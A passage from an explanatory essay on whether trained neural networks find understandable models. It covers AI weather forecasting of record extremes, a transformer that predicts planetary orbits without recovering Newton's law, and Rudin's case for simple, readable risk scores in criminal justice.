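Later studies suggest these checks did not completely remove the problem. Training with squared error rewards a network for predicting the average of the outcomes that could follow from the current weather. HRES instead calculates one possible outcome, which may be extreme.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecast errors can grow with the margin by which a record is broken even when the forecaster knows the odds perfectly, so growing errors alone do not show a failure to extrapolate. Suppose 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44°C are equally likely on a certain kind of day. The best single forecast under squared error is the average, 40°C. If the record is 41°C, the days that break it average 43°C, so the forecast is on average 3°C too low for them. Days that beat the record by at least 2°C are always 44°C, so the forecast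 is 4°C too low.

Zhang took part in a follow-up that reached a more qualified conclusion than the original study. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested HRES against GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the weather of 2022. They compared all four with the same analysis and counted false alarms as well as missed records. The results for heat were:

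| Model | Heat records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records, but about two in three of its record forecasts were wrong. Aurora rarely forecast a record but was usually right when it did. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, HRES came first, as in the earlier study. When they used a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, the networks did better at longer lead times. They also corrected each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, to measure how much information the forecasts contained, and HRES no longer had a consistent lead. A city deciding whether to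 open cooling centres might still prefer HRES, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed heatwave.

The results for heat and cold records also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. In their main test, Zhang and his colleagues followed common practice and checked the networks against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference data for every model. In forecasts of heat and cold records two days ahead, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but larger errors when checked against the operational analysis. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either reference, so the original finding is more secure for wind.

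### Newer models on records

Leonardo Olivetti, a weather researcher not involved in Zhang's study, told Carbon Brief that the networks in the study belonged to an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer networks produce ensembles of forecasts. Their training rewards realistic odds across the whole range of outcomes, so it doesn't push their forecasts toward the average. But Zhang and his colleagues expected these networks to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical data.

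For heat, that expectation now looks wrong. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physical ensemble with two Google DeepMind systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, over land worldwide in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for no record), so lower is better. A forecast of a 30% chance of a record scores 0.49 if the record happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The score covers every day, so it also penalises false alarms.

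Wessel and colleagues also included the physical ensemble after a statistical correction like the one for wind, with added terms for the seasons.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
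| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover lead times from half a day to five days. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any member of the physical ensemble had predicted either 36 or 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, had given a temperature that high a substantial probability.

Of the models humans understand, the corrected physical ensemble is the fairest to compare with the networks, because forecasting centres rarely issue uncorrected output. Correction closed more than half of the ensemble's gap in Brier score with WeatherNext 2, and the corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the networks did. But it forecast records about 40% too often, and both networks still had better scores. Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since given its physical ensemble a finer grid.

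Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, with records from 1979 to 2021. With ERA5 as the reference, all four were better than the physical ensemble on record heat and cold at every lead time tested, from two to ten days. On a score that combines the likelihood and severity of a record, they were 18 to 34% better for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold at two days. At ten days, they were 2 to 10% better for heat and 9 to 17% better for cold. Three of the four were also better on wind records, though two of these were no longer better at ten days for winds far beyond the record. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than the physical ensemble on wind records at two days.

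The networks' advantage on heat grew as Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold further above the old record, but most of this gain came from giving fewer false alarms. At the highest threshold, only 28 cases remained in the whole year, and the physical ensemble had forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often. Three of the four networks did slightly worse on the extreme events that actually happened.

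Both studies again found that the choice of reference data affected the ranking. ERA5 contains 622,799 record heat cases for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. Networks tend to do best against the dataset they were trained on, so Wessel and colleagues also used temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations. For records at these stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physical ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half. The best evidence now suggests that the networks are better at forecasting record heat. The evidence for wind is mixed, and the physical models still seem better at predicting how strong an intense storm will be.

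### What counts as extrapolation

Weather that sets a record in one place may be ordinary in another. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the region's training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues describe research that attributes this success to similar storms elsewhere in the world that were in the training data. If so, the networks applied a familiar pattern to a new place, which is useful but a weaker ability than predicting a pattern absent from the training data.

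Removing events from the training data is a cleaner test. In another study that Messori and colleagues review, researchers trained a network called FourCastNet on data without any strong tropical cyclones, and it predicted the most powerful category of storm poorly. It does substantially better on such storms when they are in the training data. This looks like a real failure to extrapolate, though in a single, fairly early network. Wessel and colleagues note that their result does not rule out such limits. It shows only that, for record heat, these limits do not currently make the networks' forecasts worse than those of the physical ensemble.

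Relying on past patterns can improve one part of a network's forecast and worsen another. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and lowered the temperature by 13.8°C in ten seconds at one location. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted when and where the front would arrive better than the operational physical models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models smoothed out the extreme drop. Researchers suspect that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually move. That would explain the good timing, and perhaps also why the networks missed what was unusual about this front.

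### How much the networks owe to physics

ERA5, the main training data for these networks, is a reanalysis, which means that ECMWF used a physical model to turn decades of observations into a complete, consistent record of past weather. There are few measurements over the southern oceans, for instance, so the model estimates the weather there from surrounding observations and the laws of physics. *Learning from nature* (2025) points out that networks trained on a reanalysis implicitly learn these physical relationships. Stockfish's first networks likewise learned from scores that a hand-written formula had helped to produce.

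Most of the work behind AIFS was therefore done before its three days of training. It learned from ERA5, which could not have been produced without the physical model. The weather results suggest that, once science has produced a good model and a great deal of data, training can improve on the model with little extra work. They are poor evidence that unrestricted training finds a good model with less work than science does.

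The networks also need the physical model every day, because most of them start each forecast from its analysis. When ECMWF prepared its upgrade for May 2026, Clare and colleagues found that the new analysis made the old AIFS less accurate, with errors in surface temperature up to 20% larger. The analysis had changed in ways that were not in the network's training data. They trained AIFS v2 on several months of the new analysis, which solved the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. A model that people understand might have had the same problem, but its developers could have looked for the assumption that no longer held.

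### Learning from observations alone

Some researchers are trying to forecast weather without a physical model. ECMWF's *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced a network that learns directly from satellite and weather-station measurements and predicts future measurements. To get a complete weather map, users have it predict what an instrument would measure at each point of a grid. Its early forecasts included a rapid freeze in the Arctic and Hurricane Ian. In November 2026, ECMWF announced that it was moving to real-time forecasts of this kind, which don't start from an analysis.

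A related system, AIFS-DOP, has reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 using only observations. According to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*, the system produced all 42 years in a single working day. The reconstruction captured storm tracks, El Niño and the warming of the lower atmosphere, and its errors in high-altitude wind were close to those of ERA5 at the same resolution. But its grid points were about 112 km apart, it made dry regions too humid, and it underestimated the strength of hurricanes.

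These results show that a network can learn a good deal about the atmosphere without learning from a physical model. ECMWF is not ready to depend on such networks, and expects ERA5 and its successor to remain the basis for training AI models. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to run two kinds of forecast side by side, one that starts from an analysis and one based purely on observations. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* supplements analyses with recent satellite images and weather station readings, partly because models trained only on analyses inherit their biases. It predicts rain better than earlier global models of either kind, and has much smaller temperature errors at stations that were not used in its training.

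Networks trained on observations are also a good place to look for physics that nobody built in. On a rotating planet, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure instead of straight from high pressure to low. AIFS-DOP had learned this balance, according to its developers' tests. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies forecasters' existing methods to the network's internal picture of the Earth. This work is an early attempt to understand networks after training, but it can most easily confirm relationships that meteorologists already know. A network can also reproduce the effects of a law without having learned the law itself, as experiments with planetary orbits show more directly.

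### Physical constraints and hybrid models

Developers can also build some physics into a network. The early version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, and it predicted light rain far too often. It also estimated total rain separately from rain from showers and thunderstorms, and the total was sometimes the smaller of the two.

Moldovan and colleagues fixed these errors by adding a last step to the network. For rainfall, this step turns any negative number into zero. For rain from showers, the network now predicts a fraction, which the last step limits to between 0 and 1 and multiplies by the total:

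shower rain = limited fraction × total rain.

If the total is 4 mm and the network's raw output for the fraction is 0.25, the forecast is 1 mm of shower rain. If the raw output is 1.3, the last step reduces it to 1 and the forecast is 4 mm, so the forecast can never exceed the total.

Moldovan and colleagues report that these limits substantially improved the rain forecasts and largely removed the excess of light rain. The limits help because they apply during training. The network no longer has to learn to output exactly zero on a dry day, since any negative number counts as zero. But AIFS still has no rule that makes it conserve mass or energy.

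A constraint like this encodes something people know, but it does not make the network understandable. A meteorologist can now be sure that AIFS will never forecast negative rain, but still can't tell why it forecasts rain for Tuesday. By contrast, anyone can follow the four constants in the correction formula for wind, but the formula contains no physics. The success of the rainfall limits is therefore not evidence that a model can be made readable without losing accuracy.

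More realistic physics doesn't always improve accuracy either. AIFS v2 has a more realistic pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics than its predecessor, but Clare and colleagues found that this did not directly lead to better forecast scores.

Hybrid models combine equations with learned parts. Often a learned model corrects the output of a physical one. Hybrids produced some of the largest and most consistent improvements in Messori and colleagues' review of 73 studies. In ECMWF's 2025 competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, a hybrid that corrected both the physical model and AIFS outperformed both AIFS alone and the systems of six forecasting centres.

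Other hybrids use the network to guide the equations. Canadian researchers pulled the large-scale weather in their physical model towards GraphCast's forecast and left the smaller scales to the equations. This made the physical model more accurate and kept the fine detail that GraphCast lacks. In a study of the floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional physical model gave useful forecasts of extreme rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the weather at the edges of its region. When a conventional global model supplied it instead, the forecasts were useful only three days ahead.

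Researchers can also put the network inside the physical model. NeuralGCM, from Google, solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a network for clouds and other small-scale processes. In South Korea, researchers replaced the part of their weather model that calculates sunlight and heat radiation with a network that was in some cases 2,000 times faster or more, without making the temperature or rain forecasts significantly worse.

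People can understand some of these hybrids much better than others. The Korean network imitates a calculation that meteorologists already understand, and they can check its output by running the original. This is close to the hope in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that people might need opaque models only for narrow tasks. In the Canadian model, people can follow how the equations turn a large weather system into local wind and rain, but GraphCast largely determines the system's predicted path, and nobody can yet explain how.

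## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

It is hard to tell how much physics a weather network has learned, partly because nobody has a short formula for the weather to compare it with. Newton's law of gravitation is such a formula for planetary orbits. It predicts them extremely well and also applies to much else. Researchers have used this law to check whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has found it.

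### What Newton's law predicts

The law gives the force F with which two bodies attract each other:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Imagine a planet with the Earth's mass but four times as far from the Sun. Since 4² = 16, the Sun pulls on it with a sixteenth of the force it exerts on the Earth.

The same law gives the length of the planet's year. A body moving in a circle of radius r at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/r, and the gravity of the Sun, with mass M, accelerates it at GM/r². Setting the two equal gives v = √(GM/r), so the planet moves at half the Earth's speed along a path four times as long and takes eight years to go round.

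Johannes Kepler could have predicted the eight years without knowing anything about forces. In the early 17th century he found that planets move in ellipses, and that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun (8² = 4³). His rules predict the positions of planets very well, but unlike Newton's law, they don't give the force on a planet or explain the tides. Einstein's theory corrects Newton's law slightly, most noticeably for Mercury. But if researchers use Newton's law to simulate orbits, no other model can predict those orbits better than the law itself.

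### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded every body's position at intervals of either a week or six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next bin from all the earlier ones.

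The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet doesn't move when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### The test of inductive bias

The network could make these predictions equally well using Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses or something else, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned new tasks from a few examples. A few examples don't determine the answer for every other case, so a learner has to extrapolate. Its inductive bias is the kind of extrapolation it tends to make.

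In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its present state, meaning the masses, relative position and relative velocity of the planet and its star. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks whose correct answer was a simple function of this state. For each task, they trained a separate copy of the network a little further, which is called fine-tuning, and recorded its answers for other orbits. If the network uses the Newtonian state, two planets in nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer, even if their pasts were very different. For comparison, they used an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly.

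The network did poorly on the test, often giving similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states. The test measures whether training on orbits makes a network tend to use the state in new tasks, so a network could fail it and still encode the state somewhere in its internal numbers.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason for such failures. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. The networks seemed to have kept only as much information about the board as they needed to predict moves.

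### The wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits data, to summarise the forces it predicted. They repeated the search on five random samples of its predictions. With m₁ for the planet's mass and m₂ for the star's, the results were:

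| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether. The same procedure applied to the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

The table is better evidence that the network had no simple law than that it behaved as if it had a different law for each sample, as Vafa and colleagues conclude. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test orbits. If the network's predictions followed no short formula, a search that allows sines and cosines might well return a different strange formula for each sample.

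The oracle also had an advantage over the network because it received the masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not have inferred the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing the force at two points on each test orbit. The masses stay constant along an orbit, so the force varies only with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The formula they recovered from it, F ∝ m₁/e^r, makes the force weaken with distance but is still wrong.

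Three leading language models of mid-2025 mostly did badly on a smaller version of the test. The prompt gave a planet's path and ten values of the force, without identifying them as forces. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team wanted to know whether AI had yet moved from prediction to understanding, not whether it could.

### Changing the training set-up

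*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training as an unrelated list of random numbers, so at first bin 3,500 is no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86. Unless the network stores positions in a way the probe misses, it can't accurately work out distances, or the forces that depend on them. Using fewer bins helps. A formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to simpler, wave-like data implies that a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

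They then dropped the bins and gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made long predictions worse, because small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. At least on this simplified data, a network trained with the right amount of noise predicted orbits better than the best network with bins, the original kind of set-up, whatever the amount of training data.

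The network still did not work mainly with forces. When it was given 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time Δt,

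next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at distance 1 accelerates towards the star at 1, and Δt is 0.2. Gravity therefore moves the next position 0.04 towards the star.

The network that learned something closer to Newton's law of gravity was worse at predicting orbits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If two successive positions, 0.2 time units apart, are each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, a tenth of the speed of a planet in a circular orbit at distance 1. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of these errors. A developer who cared only about predicting orbits would therefore choose the network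 with the longer memory. But both networks seem to have learned something close to a theory that people understand.

This experiment was easier than the original. The time between positions never varied, and every star had the same mass, so the strength of gravity depended only on distance.

### Why orbits may not be enough

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that when a network has only one task, several different models may do it equally well. More varied tasks could favour Newton's law, because ellipses don't describe chaotic motion.

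Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple example of two laws that can produce the same orbit. Newton's gravity accelerates a planet towards the centre by 1/r², where r is its distance from the centre, and a spring-like pull accelerates it by r. At distance 1 both accelerations equal 1, so a planet in a circular orbit there moves identically under either law. Even an endless, perfect recording of this orbit would not show which law was at work.

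Releasing the planet at rest from distance 2 would distinguish gravity from the spring law. The planet would accelerate at ¼ under gravity and at 2 under the spring law, so after 0.4 units of time the two predicted distances would differ by about 0.14. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) points out that the two laws remain approximately equivalent for nearly circular orbits.

This can't fully explain why the original network didn't learn the law of gravity, because its training data included planets at many distances from their stars. Under the spring law, all planets orbiting the same star would have years of equal length, but in the simulations their years differed. The data could therefore rule out the spring law, but training rewarded the network only for predicting the next position, which it could do without learning a law.

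### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit network did contain a representation of the force, and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to it. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network's own predictions. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and Internò and colleagues think this caused the network to lose information about speed and distance that was no longer needed.

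Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass. This formula is much closer to Newton's law than the formulas in the table, but the estimates were still wrong by about 25% on average. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer to probe using the same 50 test sets, so the 0.91 is probably a little too high.

As with the chess probes, finding a quantity in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict the motion of simple physical systems, including a planet under 1/r² gravity. A probe recovered the planet's energy fairly well (R² 0.80), but when they replaced the energy reading inside the network with one from another state, the next prediction did not change accordingly. They did not test force, so the force that Internò and colleagues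 found may still play a part in the predictions, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression can also search for a law directly in data about the world. In a common version, the user chooses which variables and operations to allow, such as mass, distance, addition and division. The program combines them into candidate formulas, measures how well each one fits the data, alters or recombines the best, and repeats. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other approaches: fitting coefficients to a fixed list of terms, and using properties such as symmetry to break the problem into smaller ones.

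Longer formulas can nearly always fit the data a little better, so the program has to balance accuracy against length. One way is to divide the reduction in error by the number of symbols added. Suppose adding two symbols reduces the error from 10 to 0.1, and adding another eight reduces it to 0.09. The first change reduces the error by 4.95 per symbol and the second by about 0.001, so the program selects the formula with only the first two symbols added.

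In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied this method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They used 30 years of NASA data on positions and velocities for training and the next three years for testing. Searching these data directly for a formula would have taken far too long, since ten symbols can form a trillion strings of length 12. They therefore trained a neural network first. One part calculated a force for each pair of bodies, and each body had an adjustable number that served as its mass. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that reproduced the network's forces at 500 points.

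Newton's law had the best score of more than 100 million candidate formulas. It also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The network's predictions began to drift after several months, because it had learned only to predict the next half-hour and its small errors accumulated. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9% to 1.6%. With these new masses, the formula predicted the three test years as well as it did with the accepted masses. It should also work far outside the solar system, whereas the network, like the weather networks that underestimated records, is reliable only on data similar to its training data.

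Lemos and colleagues had to assume a great deal of physics to get this result. They built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (two bodies pull on each other equally in opposite directions). They also assumed that the laws of motion are the same in every place and direction, and that simple formulas are more likely to be right. Their formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while the search that produced the strange laws in the table also allowed sines, cosines and exponentials. Their data were also cleaner than a telescope's, because NASA calculates its positions by fitting a gravitational model to observations.

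*NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports a more recent method that recovered the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids. The law still performed best on 31 asteroids that the search had not used, and the estimated strength of the Sun's gravity was within 0.06% of the accepted value.

For planetary motion, the best model is one that people can read, and the transformer's near-perfect R² did not indicate that training had found it. On familiar orbits, the transformer's errors would hardly matter for many purposes. The law's advantage was that it could also be used to calculate the force, a new task, without further training. Researchers chose planetary motion because they knew it had such a law, and other fields may not have one. Lemos and colleagues limited their formulas to a complexity of about 40 symbols and operations, which would be far too few if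 the best model of protein folding needs millions of numbers.

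## Risk scores in justice, credit and medicine

Readable models have done very well on problems like predicting who will repay a loan, even though nobody expects repayment to follow a law like Newton's. Part of the reason seems to be that chance affects the outcomes. Two borrowers with identical records can turn out differently because one of them loses a job, and no model that uses only the records can distinguish them.

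A risk score estimates how likely a person is to, for example, default on a loan, be arrested again after leaving prison, or die from an illness. The data usually form a table with one row per person and one column per fact, such as age, income or number of earlier arrests. The table often has only a few dozen columns, and the people who use the score know what each one means.

### Breiman's two cultures

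Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented the random forest, divided his profession into two cultures in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Members of the first assume that a particular formula, plus some randomness, generated the data, and they draw conclusions from their estimates of the formula's constants. Members of the second treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought that almost all statisticians belonged to the first culture, and that this had led them to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. For example, they would call a variable important because its coefficient in a linear model was statistically significant, without checking how well the model fitted the data.

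Breiman preferred algorithms but thought that accuracy conflicted with interpretability, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests predicted better, but he accepted that no doctor could interpret fifty trees at once.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. His models that used between 27 and 36 facts about each borrower had all done equally well on test data. He then tried many adjustments for particular groups of borrowers, but none improved on a single scorecard for everyone. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's scorecard was an exception.

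The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has spent much of her career building readable models, agrees with Hoadley in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She argues that his result is normal for tables of noisy data, and that Breiman saw a trade-off partly because the simple models of his time were poor. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of a new arrest by the same amount for every year of age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. CART, the decision-tree method Breiman helped develop in 1984, chooses one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have given a better tree. Programs can now compare whole small trees to find the best one, often in seconds or minutes.

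Many of the models that Rudin favours are generalised additive models, which have the form

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each x is a column of the table, and each f is a curve that can take almost any shape during training. A person can plot the curve for age, see how much age adds to the score at 20 and at 60, and do the same for every other column. The basic form of the model cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one column depends on the value of another.

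### From many good models to a simple one

Rudin's argument builds on an observation by Breiman himself that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin and her collaborators reason that if a great many good models exist, some of them are probably simple.

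To make this precise, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in some large class for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ,

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error in the class, and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong about 28% of borrowers and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 29%.

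The next step needs a measure of the distance between two models, such as the share of people for whom their predictions differ. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ of it. If a complex model's neighbourhood, meaning every model within δ of it, lies entirely inside the Rashomon set, the simple model near it must be in the set too. If the set has room for five such neighbourhoods that do not overlap, it contains at least five simple models, one in each. A larger set has room for more.

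Noise makes the set larger because disagreeing with the best model costs less when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a simple model makes a different prediction from the best model for one borrower in ten. If outcomes are certain and the best model is always right, the simple model's error is 10 percentage points higher, which puts it far outside a margin of one point. But suppose the outcomes are so uncertain that the best model's prediction has only a 55% chance of being right for each borrower. The opposite prediction then has a 45% chance, so the simple model's error is higher by only

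0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.01,

or one percentage point, and it belongs to the set.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer explanation that includes the model builder's decisions. It begins with noise, which makes a model's measured error less reliable. If a model is wrong about a share p of people, the variance of its errors is p(1 − p), so a model that is wrong about 10% of people has a variance of 0.09. If a random 20% of the outcomes then flip, the model is wrong about 26% of people and the variance rises to 0.19. As a result, training error becomes a worse guide to held-out error, and a flexible model can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

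An analyst who tests on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler kind of model. When Semenova and her colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the usual procedure for choosing the depth of a decision tree picked shallower trees. A larger share of these simpler models are nearly as good as the best one, so it is more likely that an even simpler model will perform nearly as well. The researchers observed this increase in share on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

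Analysts can look for signs of a large Rashomon set before they search for a readable model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard methods first. If the methods all reach about the same held-out accuracy, the set is probably large and a search is worthwhile. Checking first is useful because the search can be very hard. For some kinds of model, no known method finds the best simple one quickly in every case.

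### Where the argument fails

The argument for simple models depends mostly on the assumption that every complex model has a simple one close to it. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider this reasonable for tabular data, since small decision trees can approximate larger ones. But a tree five questions deep can use at most five facts about any one person. If the best predictions depend on a hundred facts at once, there may be no small tree close to the complex models, even if many of those models predict well.

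Rudin and her colleagues say that it is easy to construct cases where the set is tiny, for example when a complicated function determines the outcome with no noise. Imagine a panel of 20 switches, each set at random, and a lamp that lights when an odd number of them are on. A decision tree that asks about fewer than 20 switches will be right only half the time. Protein folding may be a natural case of something similar, since nobody has found a simple function that gets from the sequence to the shape. (Noise-free problems can also be easy. Almost any method can recognise handwritten digits in a standard test set, because the digits differ so clearly.)

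A trained network gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so imitating it with a simpler model is a problem without noise, even if the network's original task was noisy. Rudin and her colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when people try to explain a model they have already chosen. Their argument supports looking for a readable model to replace a network, but it gives no reason to think that the network itself has a simple explanation.

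With enough data, a complex model can be worthwhile even when outcomes are noisy. In the analysis by Semenova, Chen and colleagues, the main term in the limit on overfitting is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance and n is the number of training cases, so quadrupling the cases halves the term. Language is noisy by Rudin's own definition, because the same opening can continue in many ways, though she counts it among the problems with little noise. Large networks are still far better at predicting the next word than any small model. Noise helps simple models most when data are limited and some simple model is already close to the best one.

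### Predicting a new arrest

COMPAS is a commercial score that courts in the United States use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, and calculating it takes more than 130 pieces of information. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin contrasts it with a model that consists of only three rules and a default:

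1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models made similar proportions of correct predictions and false alarms. The rules look like something a police officer might have jotted down, but they came from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list that minimises

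share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Trying every possible list could take impractically long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

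This is good evidence that predicting arrests doesn't require 130 pieces of information. It is weaker evidence about the models that unrestricted training produces, because experts designed COMPAS instead of training it. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, which found that standard machine-learning methods and readable ones are about equally accurate at predicting new arrests, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

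A long questionnaire can also lose accuracy in use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a questionnaire with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. The three rules are flawed too, because they predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but a defence lawyer can see that flaw and object to it.

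### Credit

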